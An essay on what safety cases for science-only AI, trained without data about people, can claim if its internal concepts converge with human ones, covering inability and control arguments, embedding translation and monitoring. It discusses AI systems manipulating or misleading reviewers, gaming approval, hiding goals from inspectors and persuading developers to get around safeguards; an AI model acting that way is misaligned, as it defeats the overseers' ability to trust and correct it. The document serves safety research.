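# What safety cases for isolated, science-only AI can claim if its concepts resemble human ones

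## Science-only models, safety cases and representational convergence

Developers train a science-only AI on science, engineering and mathematics, and deliberately leave out information about people. The idea comes from AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI from causing serious harm. Deceiving or manipulating someone requires some understanding of what that person believes and wants. A model trained without the information needed to develop that understanding might do useful chemistry but be very bad at deceiving people.

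Machine-learning research has found that separately trained neural networks often represent the same inputs in similar ways internally. If this tendency extends far enough, a model trained only on molecules and theorems may end up with concepts much like ours. That would undermine the bolder hope that its concepts would be too unlike ours for it to understand a human mind at all. Anyone who wants to call the model safe would then need other grounds, stated in a form that outsiders can check.

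### The "STEM AI" proposal

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, called the design "STEM AI", after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers train a model purely on abstract problems from these fields. They also use transparency tools, which inspect what a network computes internally, to check that the model does not process information about anything outside this sandbox. Hubinger's version therefore relies on inspection as well as the choice of training data.

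The main benefit he expects is that the model won't have "the ability to trick us to nearly the same extent" as one with detailed models of human behaviour. He also thinks that modelling an agent, such as a human, makes a system more likely to become an agent itself, so leaving humans out might make unwanted goal-seeking easier to prevent. For the wider reasons to avoid modelling people, he points to an essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant.

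Hubinger has several doubts about the proposal. He thinks that, in the limit of training, the best-performing STEM models would probably have goals that put them at odds with humans, so the scheme depends on preventing that in practice. The sandbox condition is not enough, because a model that considers only things inside the sandbox could still build other models that consider things outside it. The design could bring large benefits in areas like protein folding or medicine, but it is no use for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. That work requires thinking about people, and the design's safety comes from not modelling them. Hubinger therefore worries that a STEM AI could speed up the building of other advanced AI without making that AI any safer.

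### What exists in 2026

Many AI systems already learn from data that contains little about people, and predict protein structures, the properties of molecules and materials, or next week's weather. These systems are narrow. A weather model can't plan an experiment, and its narrowness is enough to explain why it doesn't deceive forecasters, without assuming that its concepts are alien. Ho (2026) writes in the journal *Daedalus* that researchers still lack a generalist model that could carry knowledge across the natural sciences.

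The systems that reason across several sciences have learned from human writing. *SciReasoner* (2025) pretrnames a model on 206 billion tokens (word fragments and similar units) of scientific text, sequences, and sequences paired with text, then trains it further on 40 million instructions. The model covers up to 103 tasks. *WildSci* (2026) draws its training questions from published papers and uses general language models, which had themselves learned from human text, to write the questions and vote on the answers. General chat-style models also contribute to science directly. Anthropic (2026) describes a result in theoretical physics where people identified the problem and a language model simplified a complicated expression.

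As of October 2026, no developer appears to have published a general reasoner trained only on science. Evidence on how one would behave is therefore indirect, coming from general models, narrow models, and models whose developers removed a single topic from the training data.

### Two kinds of isolation

"Isolation" can mean two things here. Informational isolation keeps information about people from the model, mostly through the choice of training data. Channel isolation keeps the model from networks and other outside channels. A developer can have either without the other. An ordinary chatbot on a machine with no network connection has channel isolation but a great deal of information about people. A science-only model with a web browser has only informational isolation, and it would probably lose that soon by reading about people online.

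The paper *Deep Ignorance* gives a small real example of informational isolation. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), its researchers filtered out material standing in for dangerous content, such as text related to bioweapons, before training. The resulting models were less able to produce harmful information and did just as well on most other tasks. The protection was also harder to undo than safeguards that developers add after training. People, however, are a much bigger topic to remove than bioweapons.

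*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses channel isolation more fully. On its account, developers have to show that the system can influence the world only through a few intended channels and can't cause unacceptable harm through them. Its example is an air-gapped system that interacts only with a few trusted developers. Isolation makes a system less useful, since most cognitive work requires interacting with the world. Answering questions in mathematics or materials science might be affected less than most work.

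### Safety cases and inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and others have since adopted it.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, such as "the model cannot do X". Evidence, such as test results, establishes trustworthy facts. The argument is the rule for inferring the claim from the evidence. Large claims split into smaller ones. For example, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a case about cyberattacks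 whose top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That claim splits into one about help with conventional attacks and another about novel attacks.

When a safety case is split into parts that must all hold, each part needs more confidence than the whole, because doubts add up. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment with just seven components, all necessary and independent of one another. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95).

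Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments by why the harm won't happen:

- An inability argument holds that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting.
- A control argument holds that it could not do so given the measures around it, such as monitoring.
- A trustworthiness argument holds that it could cause the harm and won't, because it reliably behaves as intended.

For much more powerful systems, they add deference, which means relying on the word of credible AI advisers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents a safety case for a "Scientist AI". The name can mislead, because the case rests on honest prediction without goals, not on the AI's ignorance of people.

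Hubinger's hope for STEM AI is an inability argument. The model lacks a capability because of what went into its training, so the protection should hold wherever the model is run. Clymer and colleagues classify channel isolation as control. A control argument that depends on an air gap fails if someone removes the gap. An inability argument should still hold, because their definition requires the system to be unable to cause a catastrophe even on unmonitored servers with substantial computing resources.

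They also discuss filtered training data as part of a control argument, in which developers keep testing whether the model has relearned the missing facts and reset it if it has. They doubt how much a safety case can rely on this. Many ways of getting around safeguards, such as persuading a developer to help, don't depend on specific facts, and removing the skills behind them might be impossible without damaging the model's general reasoning. So a safety case for an isolated science-only model is mainly an inability argument, with some control measures to maintain that inability.

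Making such an argument properly is a lot of work. On the recipe that Clymer and colleagues give, a red team (people who play the attacker) first lists the strategies by which an unrestricted model or its users could cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model which fails them could not carry out those strategies. The model has to fail even after developers fine-tune it, that is, train it further to succeed, for example on human demonstrations. Developers must also show that

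- fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever capability is there,
- the model will stay incapable as it learns or changes during use, and
- the red team is good enough at finding strategies compared with real users and the AI itself.

For a science-only model, a proxy task might be to guess what a reviewer already believes, or to write a message that gets a request approved. The recipe fits badly here because it uses human demonstrations of persuasion, which the design withholds. A copy that developers fine-tune on them is no longer science-only. If the copy succeeds, the inability argument has failed by the usual standard, even though the original model might still be incapable. The developers have then learned how much data it takes for the model to succeed at the task.

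A science-only safety case would have the advantage of at least beginning with a design decision. Feakins and colleagues complain that most safety cases for AI start at deployment, when the developer tests a finished system and reports finding nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that testing is one step among many.

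*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on showing that a system is unable to cause serious harm, and that later ones will need other arguments once systems become capable of it. The science-only approach depends on developers being able to hold one capability down while the others grow.

### Representations and the Platonic hypothesis

The alienness claim, that a science-only model is safe because its concepts do not correspond to human ones, is about the model's internal representations. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its representation of that input. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point, called an embedding. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) write the representation as a function f from inputs to lists of numbers, and characterise it by its kernel, K(x,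 y) = ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩. This is the inner product of two embeddings, and it measures how similar the model's representations of x and y are.

Suppose two models have embeddings for copper, silver, gold, iron, methane and ethane. One uses 500 coordinates and the other 2,000, so we compare each item's nearest neighbours instead of the raw numbers. Copper's two nearest neighbours are silver and gold in the first model, and silver and iron in the second. The lists share one item out of two, so copper scores 0.5. The mutual nearest-neighbour measure that Huh and colleagues use is the average of these scores over all items, and it runs from 0 to 1.

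Some overlap occurs by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that unrelated embeddings score k/(n − 1) on average, where k is the number of neighbours and n the number of items. In the toy example that is 2/5, or 0.4, so copper's score of 0.5 is almost no evidence of similarity. With ten neighbours among a thousand items, the average chance score is only about 0.01.

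The present debate starts with Huh and colleagues' 2024 hypothesis that neural networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text) are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". They named it after Plato's allegory of the cave, comparing training data to the shadows on the wall. They argue that the range of possible representations narrows as models improve, because fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions.

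They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world. Events happen in sequence, and each kind of observation, whether pixels or words, corresponds one-to-one to the events. A model learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. Under mild conditions the best such model has a kernel equal, up to a constant, to the pointwise mutual information of the pair:

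K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

This is the logarithm of how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. One-to-one observations preserve these probabilities, so a model of images and a model of text learn the same kernel. The derivation requires both models to observe the same events without losing information. Huh and colleagues say that two models with fundamentally different information cannot converge to the same representation, and that special-purpose systems might not converge. The highest agreement they report between language and vision models is 0.16.

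Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence for convergence is and what it shows. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence "already overwhelming", while Gröger and colleagues find that much of it disappears once they correct for chance. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) separates the modest claim that models come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their observations from the stronger claim that they recover the structure of reality itself. Two networks could also have similar representations that don't resemble any human's, so work like *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), on whether the hypothesis extends to human brain activity, matters for the alienness claim.

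### Three strengths of convergence

"Convergence" is too loose a word to put in a safety case. It helps to separate three claims, from weakest to strongest:

1. Shared groupings. Models that receive the same inputs agree on coarse groupings, so that copper falls near silver and away from methane in both. Gröger and colleagues defend something close to this: after their correction, models still agree on which items are near which, though not on the distances.
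2. Unpaired translation. One can match the spaces of two models by their structure alone, without any examples known to correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for models that embed text. They limit their conjecture to networks with the same objective and the same modality.
3. Universal concepts. Any capable learner reaches the concepts humans use, even for things barely present in its data.

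Shared groupings would mean that a science-only model sorts metals roughly as a chemist does, which tells us little about whether it could form the idea of a promise or a lie. With universal concepts, it would have such ideas even if its data contained hardly anything about people. Huh and colleagues do not claim that concepts are universal in this sense, and the limits they set on their hypothesis count against that claim. The argument still begins by assuming convergence, to see what a safety case could claim if the model's concepts were not alien, and then tests how much convergence the evidence supports.

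## The claim that alien concepts keep a science-only model safe

Leaving human data out of training doesn't keep it out for good, since a user can always paste in an email. Alien concepts would solve this problem. If the model's concepts were different enough from ours, an email would be noise to it and a leak would do no harm. In its strongest form, the argument has three premises:

1. No correspondence: the model's concepts do not correspond to human ones.
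2. No transfer: the model therefore can't apply what it knows to people, and human material that reaches it later stays unintelligible to it.
3. No manipulation: a model that can't apply its knowledge to people or make sense of human material can't manipulate anyone.

This argument is a reconstruction, since no published design seems to state it outright. Hubinger's proposal relies on the model not having learned about people, and Scott Garrabrant's argument relies on how far a model's subject matter is from people, so neither needs alien concepts. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* comes closer, raising the possibility of an AI whose ontology (its basic inventory of what exists) includes only fundamental physics, so that it would struggle to model human psychology and use that to manipulate people. The essay also questions whether developers could keep an ontology fixed like this,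 since a system that can't form new concepts may not be able to learn much.

Jilk comes closest to the full argument in *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence* (2017). He discusses the intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which AI systems keep building more intelligent successors without human help. He argues that such systems would need a faculty for concepts and language that works much like ours. He says an AI without one couldn't predict how people would try to stop it, let alone manipulate them into helping.

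### What a useful model has to understand

Jilk also argues that an AI without this faculty couldn't use human knowledge. His example is the speed of light. To use the equations that contain it, an AI has to know what light is, recognise the instruments that measure it, and connect the words of the explanation to things in the world. An AI that couldn't do this would have to rediscover much of human knowledge through its own experiments.

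Developers presumably want a science-only model to benefit from existing chemistry, which is awkward for the alienness claim. If the model can learn from chemistry papers, its concepts correspond to ours at least in chemistry. If it can't, Jilk's argument for its harmlessness applies, but the model has lost most of its value as a general scientist.

A model could avoid this problem in two ways. Jilk says only that an AI needs the faculty in order to use human knowledge, not in order to operate in the world, so a model could learn from raw measurements and molecular structures instead of papers. A model could also have the faculty but lack particular concepts, just as someone can read chemistry fluently without knowing anything about law. But those missing concepts would be a gap in its knowledge, which later reading could fill.

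Representational convergence contradicts the no-correspondence premise. But if convergence produces only shared groupings, the premise could still hold for concepts about people. The argument would then depend heavily on the no-transfer premise, which is that a system can't understand material from an unfamiliar conceptual space.

### Matching two spaces by their structure

Suppose we have two maps of the same three towns, one with names and one with only dots. On both maps, the distances between the towns are 3, 4 and 5. There are six ways to assign the three names to the three dots, but only one matches every distance. We can therefore label the second map without knowing in advance which town any dot represents. If the towns were all 4 apart, all six assignments would fit, and we couldn't use the distances to choose between them.

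A computer can find the correct assignment by scoring each one. It multiplies each distance on the first map by the matching distance on the second and adds the three products. The correct assignment scores 3² + 4² + 5² = 50, while the other five score 49, 49, 47, 47 and 46. When the distances are all 4, every assignment scores 48.

The gap between 50 and 49 is small, so two slightly inaccurate maps could give us the wrong labels. The procedure also produces a best assignment even when the maps show different towns, and then the labels are meaningless.

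### How vec2vec translates embeddings

Jha and colleagues applied this idea to text embeddings with a system called vec2vec. They took embeddings from one encoder (a model that turns text into embeddings) and treated both the encoder and its source texts as unknown. They could freely use a second encoder on a separate set of texts, none of which appeared in the first set. They assumed only that all the embeddings came from text in a known language.

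The translation has three steps:

1. An input adapter, a small network specific to the first encoder, converts an embedding into a shared latent space, which is a common set of coordinates for both encoders.
2. A shared network processes the result in the same way whichever encoder it came from.
3. An output adapter converts the result into the second encoder's coordinates.

The translation of an embedding x is F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x))), where A₁ is the first encoder's input adapter, T is the shared network and B₂ is the second encoder's output adapter.

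Without known pairs, nobody can mark a translation right or wrong during training. Jha and colleagues instead use several indirect losses, which are penalties that training is designed to reduce. One of them, the adversarial loss, trains a second network to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and trains the translator to make that harder. It applies in both the target space and the shared latent space. This makes the translated embeddings resemble real ones as a group, but the translator could still give each text the wrong embedding.

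The other losses make such shuffling harder. Cycle consistency penalises the translator if an embedding translated to the other space and back doesn't end up where it started. A reconstruction loss does the same for an embedding that enters the shared space and comes straight back out. Vector space preservation requires two texts to be about as similar after translation as they were before, like the constraint on distances between the towns.

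Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two separate sets of a million passages, both from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. They then tested whether each translated embedding was closer to its true counterpart than to any other embedding in a batch of 8,192. Across the 20 directions of translation between five encoders, this was true of 82% to 100% of embeddings.

Six of those directions connect encoders with the same underlying network design, whose embeddings matched at least 99% of the time without translation, so the other 14 are the real test of vec2vec. In those, untranslated embeddings matched about 0% of the time, and vec2vec's translations matched 82% to 100% of the time. The translations also preserved meaning. For some pairs of encoders, existing tools could extract from the translated embeddings some information about the content of up to 80% of 50 sampled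 corporate emails, as judged by a language model.

Accuracy dropped on less familiar material. When Jha and colleagues applied the same translators to patient records full of medical jargon, accuracy in the 14 harder translation directions ranged from 1% to 60%, far above chance but often too low to be useful. Accuracy for translation to and from CLIP, a model that learned from images as well as text, ranged from 0% to 72%.

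### A simpler method

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) got similar or better results without the adversarial training. The method sorts the embeddings in each space into 20 clusters, then matches the cluster centres across spaces by how similar each is to the others in its own space, using the same kind of score as in the towns example. A single attempt is unreliable, so the method repeats this 30 times.

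The method then describes each embedding by how similar it is to each matched centre, and pairs it with the average of the embeddings in the other space that have the most similar descriptions. These pairs are rough, but good enough to fit a rotation (or reflection) of one space onto the other. The rotated embeddings give better pairs, which give a better rotation, and so on.

On the same 20 directions, Dar reports top-1 accuracies of 96% to 100%. Each run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. If something close to a rotation is enough, these encoders organise text in nearly the same way and differ mainly in how they orient it.

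All of these encoders learned from human text, though, including CLIP, which learned from images with human captions. The results show that one can translate between models of human text, but not that one could translate between a model of molecules and a model of conversation. Both methods also assume that the two sides contain the same general kind of text, as Dar states explicitly. So incompatible coordinates alone don't make a space unintelligible, but a difference in subject matter still might.

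### What a science-only model and human text have in common

The no-transfer premise isn't very plausible if the model learned from scientific prose. Such a model already knows much of the language, so it hardly needs structural matching. If it has read "the reaction failed because the catalyst was impure", it can make something of "the meeting failed because Anna was late". It knows "failed", "because" and "late", and can start to work out what a meeting is. This would be true even if developers had carefully removed every passage about psychology.

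A model that learned only from formulas, molecular structures, measurements and formal proofs is a harder case. Human text also mentions copper, silver and methane, so a translator might match the model's cluster of metals to the words for metals and use those matches to help align other concepts. Neither Jha and colleagues nor Dar tried anything like this.

Even if the translator worked for chemical concepts, it might not work for concepts about people. The words "promise" and "threat" are both far from every metal, and probably about equally far, so we couldn't use chemical landmarks to tell them apart. The science-only model may also have no concept that matches either word, in which case the translator would still produce a best match, and it would be wrong. The poor results on patient records also suggest that translation might fail here, since those encoders had much more in common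 than a molecule model and an email archive would.

The amount of leaked material also matters. When Jha and colleagues reduced the number of embeddings available from one of two encoders, accuracy was 81% with 50,000 embeddings and 1% with 10,000. A few emails would be far too little for this kind of matching, but a company's full archive might be enough if the two spaces shared suitable structure.

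In both experiments, researchers ran the translator from outside, with samples from both spaces. A deployed model might never work out such a translation by itself. But a model that can still learn doesn't need one, because it could learn about people directly from the new material, as it learned about molecules.

### The burden of proof

The translation results are therefore only suggestive about a model that has never seen prose. That weakness matters less in a safety case, because the developer has to show that the model's concepts don't resemble ours, and critics don't have to prove that they do.

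By the arithmetic Barrett and colleagues used, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 98.3% confidence in each of the three premises, if they are independent. A developer who thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the model's concepts corresponded to ours could not reach 95%, however good the evidence for the other two premises.

It is hard to see what evidence would justify such confidence. The natural test is to attempt a translation, but a failure would be weak evidence that the concepts are alien. Jha and colleagues took a pair of encoders on which vec2vec scored 91% and removed parts of the method one at a time. Accuracy fell to 0% without vector space preservation, without cycle consistency, and even when they kept every part but skipped tuning the settings. Someone who had tried only one of these weaker versions could easily have concluded that the two spaces had nothing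 in common. Dar's simpler method later scored 98% on the same pair.

If a developer reports that no translation worked, the model's concepts might be alien, or the translator might have had the wrong settings. Studies that dispute convergence can show that two models score low on a particular measure of similarity, but concepts are alien only if no usable correspondence exists, including any that a better method might later find.

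A safety case can't rely on this claim, because nobody can rule out that the model's concepts have converged with human ones. That holds even if the model is in fact unable to manipulate anyone.

### Whether alien concepts would be safe

Even if a developer could show that a model's concepts were alien, that wouldn't establish the no-manipulation premise, because influencing people doesn't always require understanding them. A website can test two headlines and keep the one that gets more clicks without having any concept of curiosity. Similarly, if developers reward a science-only model whenever a reviewer approves its report, training could strengthen whatever features win approval, including misleading ones. The model could also do harm without influencing anyone, for instance by proposing a chemical process that poisons the people who run it.

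Some researchers who take alien concepts seriously consider them dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who prominently argues that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction, has called AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth tries to trace most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to this one belief. Wentworth favours the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different minds tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts. He expects that most human concepts can be translated faithfully and reasonably briefly into a powerful AI's own terms. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point at about 10–20%.

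If Yudkowsky is right that an AI's concepts would be alien, Wentworth thinks a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable. People couldn't reliably give such an AI human values or even instructions, because it would have no faithful version of the concepts involved. Tools for inspecting it would find rough correlations that break down in new situations. The AI would also know that its goals differed from ours and would have a reason to hide them. Wentworth is describing superhuman agents that pursue goals, and a science-only model may not be one. But on his account alien concepts remove most of the technical options for making an AI safe, whereas the alienness claim is that they make it safe.

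Wentworth adds that he has oversimplified, and that alienness more realistically means a translation exists but is very long. If so, alien concepts would probably obstruct a strong model less than a weak one, because the strong model is better able to work out a long translation. A safety case needs them to obstruct strong models more.

Yudkowsky's reply is milder than the line Wentworth quotes. He expects some overlap in concepts that help to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised if an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less overlap in concepts about actions, and much less in "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. One of his examples is "easy to understand", a concept that an AI might lack if it never experiences effort. He places human values in the reflective group. He also suspects that more of his disagreement with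 Wentworth is about whether machine learning can reliably aim an AI at a chosen goal, even when the AI has a suitable concept of that goal. Wentworth answers that he doesn't expect current training methods to do this either.

Yudkowsky's view suggests a narrower alienness claim, in which a science-only model shares our concept of an electron but not our concepts of people. That might offer some protection. A comment under Wentworth's post suggests that an AI without the concept "easy to understand" might choose arguments too complicated to persuade anyone to release it. A good reply in the same discussion is that a person could learn what an extraterrestrial species finds easy to understand by observing it, without sharing its psychology. A model with enough observations of us could presumably do the same. If so, the narrower claim depends much more on how little the model has seen of people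 than on how alien its concepts are.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* expects almost the opposite about where AI and human concepts will diverge. There may be no better way to pick out everyday things like dogs and tables than by the features people already use, so an AI that has learned these concepts should keep them as it improves. In theoretical physics and mathematics, people regularly replace their concepts with more useful ones, and an advanced AI would probably take this further. The essay compares this to a modern physicist trying to explain electronics to people in the year 500.

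Theoretical science is what a science-only model would work on. If the essay is right, the model's developers might understand any concept it has of a dog but be unable to follow its reasoning about a new material. The essay warns that this gap in understanding would make it easier for a system to mislead its inspectors, even when they can examine its internal states directly. Translation methods might recover some of that reasoning, but only to the extent that the model's concepts resemble human ones.

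## Three claims that could replace alienness

A developer who no longer claims that a science-only model's concepts are alien can still argue that the model is safe. The developer could claim that the model has too little information about people to manipulate them, that it considers too few plans to find a harmful one nobody foresaw, or that a monitor would catch it whenever it starts reasoning about people. No published safety case seems to state exactly these claims, so their wording here is reconstructed from researchers' arguments.

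### No data about people

A safety case could state the claim about data like this:

> The model cannot predict people's beliefs, desires or actions well enough to deceive or manipulate them, because neither its training data nor the inputs it receives during deployment contain the information it would need to learn how.

The fullest argument for it is in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the essay by Kumar and Garrabrant that Hubinger cites. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it. For example, people might approve a design because it looks good to them after a limited time with limited information. An AI system that models people learns mostly about these procedures, and can end up satisfying them instead of giving people what they want on reflection.

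Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers run it in a sandbox on invented city data, then on much stranger data. The designs look reasonable each time and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether to trust the AI with the real city depends heavily on whether it models people. If it doesn't, it can't have tailored its designs to the reviewers, so a design that looks good is probably good. If it does, the reviewers may have approved a design partly because the AI knows what they like and what they overlook.

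Some made-up numbers show how much this could matter. Say half of all designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. A system that knows nothing about reviewers gets 10% of its bad designs past them by luck. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an approved design is good:

P(good | approved) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If a system has learned what reviewers overlook and gets 60% of its bad designs past them, the probability that an approved design is good falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. The reviewers are just as careful in both cases, but their approval is much weaker evidence in the second. This can happen even without hostility, as long as the system optimizes for approval and bad designs that look good are easier to produce than good ones.

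Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independence. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and modelling people increases the mutual information between a system's outputs and its auditors' judgement. They compare it to studying for an exam. The more you study past exams instead of the material, the more your score reflects how good you are at passing exams rather than how well you know the material.

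Leaving out human data doesn't make the audit fully independent. When developers reject a flawed design, debug the system and try again, they favour versions whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker than that inside a system that models its judges, because it acts less often. But it would presumably build up over hundreds of rounds of debugging, so a safety case should report how many versions the reviewers rejected.

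The essay also argues that developers' mistakes are less dangerous in a system that knows little about people. A sign error that makes a system minimise what it should maximise is much worse when the quantity is human welfare than when it is the number of puzzles solved. A small mistake could also turn a system with accurate models of people into one that manipulates them, because the two designs are similar.

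Garrabrant has since put more weight on another kind of similarity, which is how hard it is for an overseer to tell two kinds of thinking apart. He thinks that with perhaps twenty years of work, researchers might be able to distinguish a model thinking about physics from one thinking about people. But he sees no hope of distinguishing a model trying to manipulate someone from one modelling that person for legitimate reasons. He would therefore keep the model from thinking about people at all, because that is the restriction an overseer might be able to check.

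Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie" has a more general restriction. A genie here is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines this type as one that does not model minds in more detail than an approved set of models allows. The restriction applies to modelling its programmers, other AIs and even distant alien civilisations, but the genie could still be extremely good at understanding material objects and technology. One possible design would detect when a problem was about to require modelling a mind and handle it with an approved model. Another would be an AI that does not improve itself and whose capabilities developers have carefully limited from the start.

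Both designs would be hard to build. The first needs a reliable way to tell when the AI is modelling a person or something that people have partly affected. If human monitors approve each new topic, an option Arbital also considers, they would have to stay vigilant, and the AI might try to open a new topic about people every second.

A commenter below the entry objects that developers wouldn't accept such a large loss of usefulness. The commenter also finds it hard to imagine an AI that is under control until it starts thinking about people. That would suggest something deeply wrong with the system, which would probably cause trouble in some other way. This is a good objection to relying on ignorance to contain an AI that would otherwise turn against us. It is weaker against the audit argument, which applies even to a system with no hostile aims.

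None of these arguments depends on alien concepts. The transit designer can have exactly the same concept of a bus as its reviewers, as long as it doesn't know which flaws they overlook. The behaviorist genie may even have simple models of people. Garrabrant counts alien thinking as a disadvantage of the approach. If a system doesn't learn from people how to reason, its developers would need something like an evolutionary search to find out how it should reason, and the result would be harder to understand.

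A developer would have to show that the training data and the inputs in use contain too little about people for the system to model them, which may be difficult even for scientific data. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that a transit system is for human passengers, and that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever set them. The developer would also need behavioural tests, for example that the model predicts reviewers' decisions no better than a program that always guesses the most common one. Mutual information can't yet establish whether a system models people. Garrabrant says that he didn't mean it as the actual measure, and that the right concept may not exist yet.

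### Few options

The claim about search is more numerical:

> In each use, the deployed system generates and compares at most n plans of at most k steps, and the probability that it selects a harmful plan its developers did not foresee is below p.

Several researchers suggest keeping an AI focused on the short term, usually as one precaution among many. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggest letting an AI agent plan only over a short horizon, so that it is less able to devise complex and dangerous plans. The Cold Takes post *High-level hopes for AI alignment* considers "myopic" systems, which focus on short-run goals, alongside systems whose training leaves out certain kinds of information. Hubinger sees two main options for STEM AI. Developers could try to stop the model from running any search of its own, or make sure that any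 search it does run is myopic.

The claim needs both a short horizon, which limits how far ahead the system plans, and a cap on candidates, which limits how many plans it compares. With only a short horizon, the system could still do harm with a one-step plan if it compared enough of them.

The case for limiting the number rests on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working well once someone optimises for it. Bengio and colleagues describe two correlated objectives, A and B. Developers want A but can't define it precisely, so they measure B as an approximation. Improving B also improves A at first, but with enough optimisation A gets worse while B continues to improve. For a chemical process, B might be the predicted yield, and A might be whether a sensible chemist would be willing to run the process.

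Now suppose that one plan in 100,000 gets an excellent score on B by doing something terrible for A. If the system draws n plans at random, the probability that at least one of them is of this kind is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

The chance of finding at least one of these harmful plans is about 0.01% in a search of ten plans and 63% in a search of 100,000. These plans score so well that a system that picks the highest-scoring plan will usually choose one if it finds one. The smaller search is therefore much safer in this example, but it also misses most of the brilliant, harmless plans.

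A trained model doesn't draw plans at random. The first ten plans it produces may reflect a much larger search that it effectively carried out during training, in which case limiting the search at inference would achieve much less than the formula implies.

The evidence would also have to cover the whole system in use. A user can ask the same question a thousand times, or write a program that feeds each answer into the next question. Bengio and colleagues warn that such a loop can turn even a question-answering AI into an agent. So developers would need to limit retries and outside programs as well as each call to the model.

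They would then need to estimate how often the model's plans are harmful. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 independently sampled plans and find no harmful ones, since 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Checking this many plans would be expensive, but the bigger problem is that reviewers could miss the unforeseen harms the claim is about. A reviewer who doesn't know that a reaction produces a toxic by-product will mark the plan as safe.

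### A monitor for thoughts about people

The data claim fails if the model learns about people anyway. A claim about monitoring allows for that:

> If the model starts to reason about people, a monitor detects this with probability at least d before any resulting output leaves the system, and the system then stops.

The transparency tools in Hubinger's proposal serve this purpose. They only have to detect when the model uses what it has learned about people, not prevent it from learning about them.

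The claim makes more sense for a science-only model than for an ordinary chatbot. A chatbot reasons about people in almost every conversation, so an alarm triggered by such reasoning would be useless. The same alarm might be informative in a model that is supposed to think only about crystals. This is why Garrabrant wants to treat all thinking about people as suspect, without trying to separate innocent from manipulative thinking.

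To measure d, developers could train copies of the model on some material about people, give them tasks where that knowledge helps, and count how often the monitor detects it. They would also need to measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary scientific work. A monitor that wrongly stops 1% of 10,000 daily runs would cause 100 interruptions a day, and staff might soon ignore it. The tests would also have to include models that learned about people in ways the developers hadn't planned, and such models are much harder to produce on purpose.

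Alien concepts would actually weaken this claim, because a monitor has to recognise the model's concept of a person.

### Oversight or ignorance

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, agrees with Garrabrant that modelling people is close to manipulating them and makes a system harder to oversee. He would rather see AI systems do physics and engineering than sales and marketing. But he thinks researchers should mostly work on better oversight, and he wouldn't put resources into AI that is ignorant of people.

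One reason is that he doubts developers could build a general scientific reasoner this way. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, shows that an AI can do excellent scientific work without knowing much about people, but it solves only one kind of problem. A system that couldn't learn from people would probably need something like evolution to learn general reasoning, and learning from people is much easier.

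His alternative is iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), in which people, helped by copies of a model, provide the training signal for its next version. He thinks IDA is more than a hundred times as likely to work when one considers the whole plan and not only its risks.

He also argues that how much a system learns about people depends mainly on its task and less on who provides the feedback. A physics system that people train through IDA might still know little about them. But he conceded to Garrabrant that oversight teaches a model something about people when overseers judge its reasoning as well as its results.

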